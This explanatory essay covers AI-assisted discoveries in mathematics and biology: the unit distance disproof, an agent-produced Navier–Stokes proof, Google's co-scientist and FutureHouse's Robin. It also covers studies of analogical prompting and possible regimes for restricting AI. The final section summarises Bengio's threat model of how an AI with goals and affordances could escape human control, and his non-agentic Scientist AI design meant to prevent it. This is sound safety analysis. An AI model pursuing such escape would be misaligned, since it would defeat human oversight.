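In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A straight line of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n. Erdős noticed that a finer grid can give more, because some diagonals also have length one. If the spacing is 1/5, a point three steps across and four steps up is one unit away, since 3² + 4² = 5². Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* compares this with a spacing of 1/√65, which allows more such diagonals because 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² both equal 65.

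| Grid spacing | Neighbours one unit away | Pairs in a 16 × 16 grid | Pairs in a 36 × 36 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 480 | 2,520 |
| 1/5 | 12 | 976 | 6,456 |
| 1/√65 | 16 | 912 | 7,632 |

The finest spacing loses in the small grid because many of the 16 neighbours fall outside it. By matching the spacing to the number of points, Erdős got

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. More exactly, for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would eventually stay below n^(1 + ε). The best upper limit that anyone had proved, about n^(4/3), dates from 1984 and is much higher, but most experts thought Erdős was right.

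In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The model didn't give a value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that 0.014 works. At that rate, the guaranteed number of neighbours per point doubles only when n grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹, but it still eventually overtakes every square grid.

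### How number theory came into it

Mathematicians had linked grids to number theory before the model's proof. They can treat each grid point as a Gaussian integer, a number of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. A step between two points is then also a number, and the problem becomes finding many numbers of size one that share a small denominator.

Factorising supplies them. The number 5 is prime among ordinary integers, but it splits among the Gaussian integers into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by its mirror image gives

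(2 + i) ÷ (2 − i) = (3 + 4i) ÷ 5

which is the diagonal with sides 3/5 and 4/5. The prime 13 splits as well, and each additional prime of this kind doubles the supply of steps. But it also requires a finer grid, and so more points, which uses up nearly all the gain.

The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the model's proof, which works roughly as follows.

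1. Replace the Gaussian integers with the whole numbers of a larger system, called a number field. Each of these numbers has f coordinates, and each coordinate is a point in a plane. Together the numbers form a grid in a space of 2f dimensions.
2. Choose a prime that splits into f pairs of mirror-image factors. Each pair offers a choice like the one between 2 + i and 2 − i, so a single prime can produce a number of steps that grows exponentially with f.
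3. Use a type of field in which a number of size one in one coordinate has size one in all of them. A step of this kind can't carry a point far in any direction.
4. Take the grid points inside a bounded region and keep one coordinate of each. This flattens the grid into a plane, where the steps still have length one.

The number of steps is at least (k + 1)^f ÷ h, where k is how many times the construction may use each pair of factors and h is the class number, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails in the field. If h were at most 10^f, choosing k = 29 would leave at least 3^f steps. A large enough k also makes up for the pairs the construction loses at the edge of the region.

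The number of points, n, and the number of neighbours per point therefore both grow exponentially with f. For example, if there were 1,000^f points and each had 2^f neighbours, that would be about n^0.1 neighbours per point, however large n became. Erdős had thought a fixed power like this was impossible.

The last step was to show that suitable fields exist for larger and larger f. A theorem Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s guarantees this through infinite sequences of fields called class field towers. In the example Alon and colleagues work out, the prime 101 splits in every field of the tower. Their version raises the exponent above 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed increase refutes the conjecture.

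### Why mathematicians had missed it

Most of the ideas had already been published. Number theorists had built towers in which chosen primes split and used such towers to design error-correcting codes. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used splitting primes in a similar argument. The new step was to let the number system grow without limit in a problem about a flat plane. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new and had "just executed like an amazing mathematician".

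Sawin explains why this step was hard to find. The natural first attempt, picking one larger field and letting the region grow, gives the same bound as Erdős's grid for any field. Nothing suggests that a sequence of larger fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size. He thought of letting the size increase, but that kind of argument takes a long time and often fails.

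Thomas Bloom lists what a mathematician would have needed: time to spend on the problem, a serious wish to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, confidence in number fields, and a good knowledge of class field theory. Only the last is a matter of breadth, since the others have more to do with patience and with what seems worth trying. Arul Shankar read the model's recorded reasoning and found that most of it was spent looking for a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it had the right one.

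Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who studied the proof could have found a counterexample in about the same time. But nobody had a reason to bring them together, and she had never heard of the problem. The burden of knowledge creates this difficulty for any team of specialists.

Timothy Gowers tries to measure how hard the discovery was. He imagines giving an expert the shortest set of hints that would let them reconstruct a proof. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

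2^k + t

because someone without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits of hints would mean 1,024 attempts, and twenty bits about a million. "Look for a counterexample" is worth about one bit, or somewhat more because it was so unexpected. Gowers guesses that the whole set for this proof would be fairly short, and much shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof on a related problem of Erdős's. He suspects that AI currently has an advantage where a solution needs wide knowledge and many attempts but few surprising ideas. He doesn't expect it to stay limited to such problems for long.

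Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues soon reused the idea, using large number fields to disprove the sum-product conjecture, which says roughly that a set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products. In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), they say that OpenAI's unit distance counterexample inspired them, and that GPT-5.5 Pro served as a sounding board and suggested one lemma. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) describes a test in which the model was given the unit distance proof and told to apply the same approach, and classes this as human-guided work. In that test, a person had already done the valuable part, which was seeing that the two problems were alike.

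### Whether a narrower system could have found it

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Staff ran it on a collection of Erdős problems without software to guide the search for proofs. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition.

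Outsiders could check the proof but not this account of its origin. Scientific American reported that no external expert had seen the model's original output, and Smithsonian magazine reports that OpenAI published only a "rewritten summary" of its reasoning. OpenAI's announcement also leaves out the model's size, its training data, and how many of the other problems it failed to solve. A general-purpose model can still get most of its skill from heavy training on proofs. OpenAI's account does have some indirect support. Understanding AI reports that a University of Michigan mathematician got GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. It also reports that the model OpenAI used succeeded only about half the time, even when allowed the most computation.

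A propose-and-score system such as AlphaEvolve would probably have missed this construction if it had scored actual arrangements of points by counting unit distances, because the new patterns beat grids only when n is enormous. Understanding AI shows a simple pattern of the same kind with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, whereas the 36 × 36 grid has 7,632 with fewer points. Finding the construction required reasoning about infinitely many cases at once.

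A language model specialised in mathematics is a much more plausible alternative. The discovery connected discrete geometry to algebraic number theory, which human specialists treat as distant fields but which are both covered in the mathematical literature. Nothing in the proof came from biology or physics. The case is good evidence that the model needed broad mathematical knowledge and open-ended reasoning, but it gives little reason to think that the model also needed knowledge outside mathematics.

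### Navier–Stokes and ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a fluid can do this. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up while its energy stays finite. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid throughout.

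The system was an unreleased general model running as thousands of agents, and people steered it more than they had in the unit distance case.

1. Staff gave separate groups of agents four versions of the problem. Two asked for a proof that the fluid stays smooth, and two for a disproof.
2. They also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours, by showing that a fluid without viscosity can break down with no outside force.
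3. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each, and passed these on in new prompts. The group that succeeded had received such prompts.
5. That group, of about 10,000 agents, reached a solution some 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

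The agents used about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. OpenAI's executives said the Navier–Stokes solution cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

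The general strategy came from people. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had realised that the outside force, which mathematicians often overlooked, might be enough to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in a personal capacity, developed this approach with the help of language models. On 15 August they used it to show that the Euler equations, which leave out friction, break down.

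OpenAI says it started its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours, which it later connected to these two men. Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex and asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. According to Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, he says he got no answer. He also says OpenAI proposed a paper crediting its model without Alpöge's name, but Bubeck denies asking for the name to be removed. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. But it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

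The agents would have supplied the strategic idea if they had arrived at the forced approach when given only the problem. But staff assigned some groups the versions that allow a force, after hearing that somebody had made a breakthrough. The agents seem to have contributed the construction itself and an enormous amount of technical work, which could still be a great achievement. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result by far the most important proof yet from an AI model, if it survives further scrutiny.

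Scientific American wrote that the Lean check "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness, though people still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the problem the Clay Institute posed. The institute had not accepted the proof in the days after the announcement, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. By 22 September, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the paper could help the field after serious rewriting. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners signed a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians, and OpenAI has since set up an independent advisory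 group to help review and explain its results.

As with unit distances, the argument appears to use only mathematics. The unusual features were the strength of the model, the number of agents and the hours they ran. This is much stronger evidence for the value of scale and autonomy than for the value of knowing many sciences.

### Google's AI co-scientist

In some cases in biology, a general model proposed a hypothesis and people tested it in a laboratory. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) introduced Google's AI co-scientist, in which several copies of Gemini 2.0, a general language model, do different jobs.

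1. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language and can attach papers.
2. A generation agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
3. A reflection agent reviews each one for correctness, novelty and whether anyone could test it.
4. A ranking agent holds a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs and earn Elo ratings, as chess players do. In the standard chess formula, a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76 percent.
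5. An evolution agent combines or simplifies the best hypotheses, and a meta-review agent turns recurring criticisms into advice for the next round.

The ratings depend on a language model's judgement, so a high rating does not show that a hypothesis is true. Google therefore worked with laboratories to test some of the system's hypotheses. In one test, the system suggested existing compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and specialists chose some of them to try. One, called KIRA6, slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. In another, Gary Peltz at Stanford looked for drugs against liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. Two of the three types of drug that the system suggested worked in lab-grown liver tissue, while the two drugs Peltz had picked himself did not. The comparison was very small, and a critic told *New Scientist* that the suggested drugs were already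 known to act against fibrosis.

The best-known test came from José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London. They study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like particles, and wanted to know how the same pieces had got into different species. After years of work, they had found that the DNA makes its own particle heads but takes tails from various phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so using different tails lets the DNA reach different species. The team hadn't yet published this when they put the question to the co-scientist, which ranked the same explanation first two days later.

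However, parts of the answer were already in print. *New Scientist* pointed out that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same team, which reported that these pieces of DNA take phage tails. The system still had to suppose that they could use tails from phages that infect other species. Penadés said that all the parts of the answer had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

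This looks a lot like Swanson's A-B-C pattern. One set of papers linked the DNA to phage tails, and another linked tails to the bacteria that a phage can infect. A program that counts shared terms might have listed the connection, though probably among many others. The co-scientist ranked it first and explained the mechanism. But all the knowledge came from microbiology, so a model specialised in biology, with similar reasoning ability and the same search tools, could plausibly have found it too.

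### Robin and dry macular degeneration

Robin, from the non-profit research organisation FutureHouse, also uses the results of experiments to choose the next ones. *Robin* (2025) describes how its developers started the system with the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a common cause of blindness.

Robin's literature agents proposed increasing phagocytosis, the clearing of debris, in the cells that support the retina. They suggested a laboratory test and a list of drugs, which researchers tried on cultured cells. Another agent analysed the results and found that Y-27632, which blocks the enzyme ROCK, increased phagocytosis. Robin next proposed measuring how the drug changed gene activity. The results suggested that a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells was involved. In a second round, Robin suggested ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which worked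 better than Y-27632.

Robin proposed the hypotheses, planned the experiments and analysed the main data, while people did the physical experiments. It found a new use for an existing drug, not a new mechanism. Ripasudil was already a glaucoma treatment in Japan, and ROCK inhibitors were familiar in research on retinal cells, so Robin connected neighbouring areas of eye research. A program that ranks drugs for diseases might also have suggested ripasudil, but it couldn't have designed the follow-up experiment or revised its suggestions based on the data. A specialised language model with the same tools might have done both.

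The evidence so far is that ripasudil makes cultured cells clear more debris. It is still unknown whether the drug would slow vision loss in patients.

### The disputed enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If the group gave Claude the central observation, Claude may have contributed something closer to interpretation than to discovery. Settling that would require a record of what the group told Claude and what Claude added.

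Buckmaster's complaint about Codex raises the same problem. Scientists increasingly use general models to work on unpublished ideas, which can make it very hard to tell later where an idea came from. A narrow system such as AlphaFold causes less of this confusion, because it returns a protein structure and the scientist knows what the input was.

### Proofs and experiments

Mathematicians can check results more conclusively than biologists can. A correct proof settles a question no matter how it was found, and Lean can verify a very long one in hours. A broad model can therefore try many unlikely combinations, such as applying class field theory to a geometry problem, even though most of them fail. OpenAI's model could fail half the time on the unit distance problem and still produce a valid proof.

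In biology, a good explanation still has to be tested. Penadés's team knew the co-scientist's answer was correct because they had already spent years doing the experiments. If they had asked it first, they would have received a ranked list of plausible ideas and still had to do most of that work. A new drug that works in a dish must then go through animal studies and clinical trials, which take years.

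Novelty is also much easier to establish in mathematics than in biology. A valid disproof of a famous conjecture that has been open for 80 years is almost certainly new, even if it reuses old methods without credit, as Wood complains the model's paper did. A biological hypothesis may already be partly stated in several papers or recorded in a laboratory's unpublished notes. The successes in mathematics are therefore stronger evidence that general models can produce original ideas, but weaker evidence about what they can do in medicine, where ideas are harder to check and the best examples so far have mostly combined findings from within one field.

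## Whether general models connect distant fields unprompted

General models have read far more medicine than any doctor, yet their best results in medicine have mostly combined findings from one field. In the 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He said a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things caused the same symptom and see a cure. Swanson made much the same kind of connection in his work on fish oil.

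Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He said that biology mostly requires knowing a lot of things, and that the models knew a lot but weren't yet skilled enough to put it together. The economist Tyler Cowen had joked in 2023 that models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". He was less sure in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (February 2025), where he noted that Patel had received no good answers.

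### Frozen models and daydreaming

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, suggests that models lack two abilities. The first is continual learning. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it learns nothing lasting from its own work. Gwern compares this to amnesia, and knows of nobody with amnesia who produced a major new idea. The second is background thinking, which can give people ideas while they are doing something else. A model works only when someone gives it a task, and only on that task.

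Gwern proposes imitating background thinking with a loop.

1. A program picks two pieces of information at random from a store.
2. A language model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy or a testable hypothesis.
3. A model acting as a critic scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds good results to the store, where later rounds can combine them with something else.

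The last step keeps the search from running out of pairs. In a store of 10,000 concepts, each new idea can be paired with 10,000 others. But nearly all pairs are useless, and Gwern guesses that daydreaming could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use.

Science may be able to supply that much computation. The earlier example of ten fields had about 50 million pairs of concepts. If a model used 1,000 tokens on each pair, one pass would take 50 billion tokens, less than half of what OpenAI's agents used on the Navier–Stokes problem. A pass over every pair of the 112,805 biomedical items in Wren's study would take 6.4 trillion tokens, nearly 50 times what the agents used. The critic is a bigger problem, because language models tend to judge hypotheses leniently, and a lenient critic would fill the store with bad ideas.

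### What the results of 2026 settle

Models have now made discoveries, so Patel's question is out of date in its original form. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, looked for changes in the overall rate of discovery. It found that AI had helped to solve three mathematics problems from well-known lists that year, including the Jacobian conjecture, which was disproved by a counterexample. METR considers this weak evidence of acceleration.

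The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six in 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026, and AI found at least 18 of those. Vulnerabilities are quick to check, and finding them doesn't obviously require connecting distant fields. METR saw no clear acceleration in seven long-running measures of algorithmic efficiency, though it counted only public discoveries.

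Many of these discoveries began with a generic prompt, such as a request to find a vulnerability in a program. METR warns that such prompts can hide human expertise in choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. In the unit distance case, OpenAI's model connected geometry to number theory, apparently without anyone telling it to, but people had given it the problem. The person Patel imagined would notice a cure that nobody had asked for. None of the discoveries described so far was unrequested in this way, and even Robin started with the name of a disease.

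The unit distance result also weakens Gwern's explanation. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model daydreamed or kept learning between problems, so neither ability seems necessary for every discovery. They may still matter for noticing a connection when nobody has asked a question.

### Three ways of asking

Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, tested whether models look beyond the obvious fields once they have a question. They collected 266 papers that had solved a biomedical problem with an idea from another field, and used the problems from 50 of them. A language model rewrote each problem to remove hints about the field the idea came from. The researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in three different ways, to propose existing methods that might solve the problem.

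- **Plain:** the model looks for a method that could solve the problem.
- **Other field:** the model first names another field with relevant methods, then looks for one there.
- **Analogy:** the model first lists the objects in the problem and the relations between them. It then finds a field in which different objects have the same relations, and uses the matching objects to search that field for a method.

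The third way follows the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy, in which relations carry over from one field to another but the objects' own properties don't. The model is prompted to match objects by function, so it should match two objects because each "delivers payload", but not because each "is liquid".

The table shows the average number of fields each model named in 50 answers to one problem and the share of its solutions that counted as novel.

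| Model | Fields: plain | Fields: other field | Fields: analogy | Novel: plain | Novel: other field | Novel: analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 10.3 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 8.8% | 27.2% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.1 | 3.2 | 15.4 | 8.6% | 37.9% | 68.8% |

When asked plainly, the models drew on three or four fields across 50 attempts. Telling them to look in other fields hardly changed the number, and Gemini used fewer. This is an example of mode collapse, a model's tendency to give near-identical answers when asked repeatedly for different ones.

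The solutions were also alike. Shen, Druckmann and Zou measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different answers a set contains:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between answers, divided by the number of answers. For two answers with a similarity of 0.8, they are 0.9 and 0.1, so the pair counts as 1.38 answers. The three models together gave 150 answers to each problem, which counted as 5.8 different solutions with the plain prompt, 8.3 with the other-field prompt and 15.9 with analogies.

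Asking only for a method from another field produced 37 to 49 percent of the total rise in novelty, depending on the model. GPT-5.2's results show that novelty depends on more than the number of fields used. With analogies, it drew on barely one more field than with the other-field prompt, but its share of novel solutions more than doubled. Its analogies came from more distant fields, and matching the objects may have led it to less familiar methods within them.

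"Novel" here means only that a language model searched for related papers and judged that nobody had already applied the method to that biomedical problem. A method that nobody has tried because it obviously wouldn't work would count as novel.

Four biomedical AI researchers therefore compared 50 pairs of solutions, one from an analogy and one from the other-field prompt. They judged the analogy solution more novel 78 percent of the time, but considered only 67 percent of the analogy solutions reasonable, compared with 86 percent of the others. If novelty and reasonableness were independent, about 40 percent of analogy solutions would be both, compared with 25 percent for the other-field prompt. That would reduce the advantage of analogies from a factor of 2.1 to 1.6. The real advantage could be smaller, since the most novel proposals are probably less likely to be reasonable.

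### From earthquakes to the brain

One of the analogies concerned electrical signals from sources inside the brain.

| Brain | Earth |
|---|---|
| Source of the signal | Point where an earthquake starts |
| Brain tissue | Crust and mantle |
| Electrical signal | Seismic wave |

In both cases, a hidden source sends out a signal, the signal weakens as it crosses uneven material, and sensors outside record a mixture of signals. From this the system reached the double-difference method, which seismologists use to locate earthquakes. They don't know exactly what the rock is like, so their predicted arrival times are slightly wrong. The method compares two nearby earthquakes recorded at the same station:

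residual = (t₁ − t₂) observed − (t₁ − t₂) predicted

Suppose seismologists predict that two waves will arrive after 10.0 and 10.5 seconds, but both waves cross a patch of slow rock that the seismologists don't know about and take 10.3 and 10.8 seconds. Each prediction is off by 0.3 seconds, but the predicted and actual gaps between the arrivals are both 0.5 seconds, so the error cancels and the residual for the gap is zero.

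This analogy has a serious flaw if the sensors are electrodes on the scalp. The method relies on measuring travel times, but electrical signals from the brain reach the scalp almost instantly. A neuroscientist might keep the general idea of comparing neighbouring sources to cancel errors caused by the tissue. But somebody who understands both fields has to notice the problem first, because the novelty score doesn't reveal it.

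### Four biomedical tests

Shen, Druckmann and Zou also chose one promising solution for each of four biomedical problems and had an AI coding agent implement it.

| Problem | Analogy | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how individual cells respond to a chemical | Consumers who react differently to the same economic policy | A finite mixture model, which divides a population into groups | Combined with an existing method, it cut the error in the predicted range of responses from 1.65 to 0.13 |
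| Finding which signals between cells have an effect | A radio receiver picking out a signal from noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | It beat 14 other methods on one measure and was competitive on another |
| Isolating the influence of one brain hemisphere on the other | Traffic between communication networks | PCMCI, a way of finding causes in data over time | Its estimates agreed well with the published method's (correlation 0.73) |
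| Predicting the properties of short strands of genetic material | The value of a chess piece on each square | Features that depend on a unit's position in the strand | It beat a simple linear model in 11 of 12 comparisons |

These results show that some of the ideas are usable, but they are less impressive than they look. With extra features, the chess method equalled or beat the best published result in four of the 12 comparisons, though the margins were within the reported uncertainty. It was well behind in some of the others. Finite mixture models and signal-to-noise ratios are standard statistics that biologists already use for other purposes, so connecting economics to cell biology was a smaller step than the distance between the fields suggests.

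It is also hard to tell from the tests how much the models themselves know, because the researchers used Perplexity Deep Research, which searches the web, for this part of the study. They chose it because the other models sometimes invented sources and code. They didn't implement any solutions from the plain prompt, so it isn't clear that analogies led to better methods than ordinary questions would have.

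### Repeated comparisons in everyday language

A second study, *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026), found similar repetition in a wider range of models. The researchers gave ten models short stories and metaphors instead of research problems. Five were closed commercial models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and five were small open models of up to about 9 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten analogies for each story or metaphor, and the researchers grouped the analogies by subject.

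Even when the prompt asked for variety, ten analogies fell into only about two groups on average. For example, given a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", a model repeatedly used books and quiet rivers. Grok 4.5 was the most varied, with 3.5 groups, but Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, had three. The researchers found no clear advantage for the closed models. Different models also tended to make similar comparisons, so using several of them adds less variety than expected.

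Changing how a model picks its words made the analogies more varied, but often somewhat worse. The method that gave Phi-4-mini its most varied analogies lowered their average quality from 4.28 to 3.80 out of 5. Everyday metaphors require little specialist knowledge, so small models might do worse on research problems. Still, the study suggests that repetition doesn't go away as models become larger and more capable.

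### Ideas that looked better on paper

Researchers had seen the same repetition when they asked models for research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared ideas from 49 experts in natural language processing with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system produced about 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them weren't duplicates. It expanded these into full project proposals and ranked them by comparing them in pairs.

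Expert reviewers who didn't know which ideas came from a person rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas (5.64 versus 4.84 out of 10) but slightly less feasible. However, when Shen, Druckmann and Zou reused these scores, they found that two reviewers of the same idea agreed on whether it was novel only 57 percent of the time.

The follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. Each was randomly assigned one idea, from either an expert or the model, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind. Scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, and the model's earlier lead disappeared. On several measures, the human ideas scored higher.

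Those ideas came from a 2024 model. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that even a much stronger model can do the technical work on an open-ended question without producing research that experts accept.

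All three studies were about AI research, so they don't test whether models can connect distant fields. They do show that ratings of an idea on paper poorly predict its value, which is a problem for any experiment that only scores ideas for novelty.

### Latent breadth or a good procedure

One explanation for the analogy results is that the models already have the breadth they need, and a fixed procedure gets them to use it. The analogy prompt doesn't mention seismology or chess, so both the choice of field and some information about its methods have to come from the model. This explanation fits Cowen's joke that nobody had asked. If it is right, broad training is valuable but easily left unused, and scientists could get more from current models with a better procedure that costs about two cents per problem.

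The other explanation is that the creativity comes mostly from the procedure, which people designed from a theory of human analogy. The model follows instructions to ignore surface features, list relations and look for the same relations elsewhere. A smaller model might be able to follow those instructions and use a search engine for the rest. Small models did about as well as large ones on the everyday analogies, which gives this explanation some support. Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's cheaper and faster line, also produced the most novel solutions of the three models in the biomedical study. But even a small general model is trained on text from many fields, so these results are stronger evidence against the need for scale than against the need for breadth.

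The two explanations predict different results for models that vary in size and breadth.

| Model using the procedure | If the procedure releases breadth | If the procedure does the creative work |
|---|---|---|
| Large and broad | Large gain | Large gain |
| Small and broad | Gain depends on how much it knows about other fields | Nearly as large a gain |
| Large, trained only on biomedicine | Little gain | Nearly as large a gain if it can search other fields' papers |

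Researchers could test this by giving all three models the same problems with the plain, other-field and analogy prompts, both with and without a search engine. Some runs should use a field picked at random. If random fields worked as well as the ones the models chose, the models' choice of field would contribute little. Swapping models between the two steps would show whether breadth matters more for finding the analogy or for finding a method in the other field.

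The researchers would have to implement the solutions without knowing which prompt produced each one, then measure how many worked. If 10 percent of solutions from one prompt worked and 20 percent from another, they would need about 200 from each to detect the difference reliably. That is far too many for laboratory experiments, but coding agents could probably test that many for data analysis problems like the four that Shen, Druckmann and Zou tried.

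## What science would give up if AI were restricted to tools

Governments may have to decide how to restrict AI long before anyone runs those tests. The loss to science would depend on which restriction they chose. Consider four possible regimes:

1. Developers may build only narrow systems.
2. They may also build general models, as long as the training stays below a compute cap.
3. They may build general models of any size, but these models may only answer questions and may not act.
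4. Developers face no restriction.

Aguirre's proposal is closest to the second regime, though its requirements also depend on autonomy. The regimes don't fall into a simple order from strict to lenient, because the second limits scale and the third limits autonomy. All four allow narrow systems, including autonomous ones such as King's robot scientist Adam. The table shows how some earlier examples would fare under each regime.

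| Contribution | Narrow only | General, below a cap | General, answers only | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's structures, halicin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenScholar's answers from the literature | No | Yes | Yes, if ordinary software runs the searches | Yes |
| The AI co-scientist's explanation of how DNA spreads between bacteria | No | Probably | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
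| Robin's drug for macular degeneration | No | Probably | Only if people direct each step | Yes |
| The unit distance disproof | No | Unknown | Probably | Yes |
| The Navier–Stokes proof | No | Unknown | Only with much more human work | Yes |

Gemini 2.0, the co-scientist's model, probably took far less compute to train than Aguirre's cap allows. OpenAI hasn't said how much compute went into the models behind its two proofs, so outsiders can't tell whether the cap would have stopped them.

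Science would lose by far the most under the first regime, which would take away every general language model, including the small ones that scientists use to search papers and write analysis code. Regulators would also have to decide whether a specialised model such as Cell2Sentence-Scale counts as narrow, since Google built it from a general one.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues offer the fullest design for the third regime, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). They argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world) to escape human control. Scientist AI has intelligence, including broad knowledge, but no goals, and its affordances are minimal because it can only calculate probabilities.

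The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what caused the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. The system doesn't settle on one theory. It gives each theory a weight proportional to

2^(−length) × P(data | theory)

where length is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. Suppose theory A takes 100 bits and theory B takes 103. A starts with eight times the weight of B because it is simpler. If the data are 16 times as probable under B, then B ends up with twice the weight of A. With no other candidates, the system would give B a probability of 67 percent and A 33 percent.

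It could then suggest an experiment to tell them apart. Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle:

1. The system weighs the theories against the existing data.
2. It proposes experiments that should reduce its uncertainty.
3. A second copy of the system checks for experiments that are dangerous or unethical.
4. People run or simulate the experiments that pass.
5. The results join the data, and the cycle starts again.

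The second step is to calculate how much uncertainty an experiment would remove. Two equally likely theories, A and B, leave one bit of uncertainty. If both predict the same result, the experiment will remove none of it. If A gives a positive result a 90 percent chance and B gives it 10 percent, the experiment will remove 0.53 bits on average.

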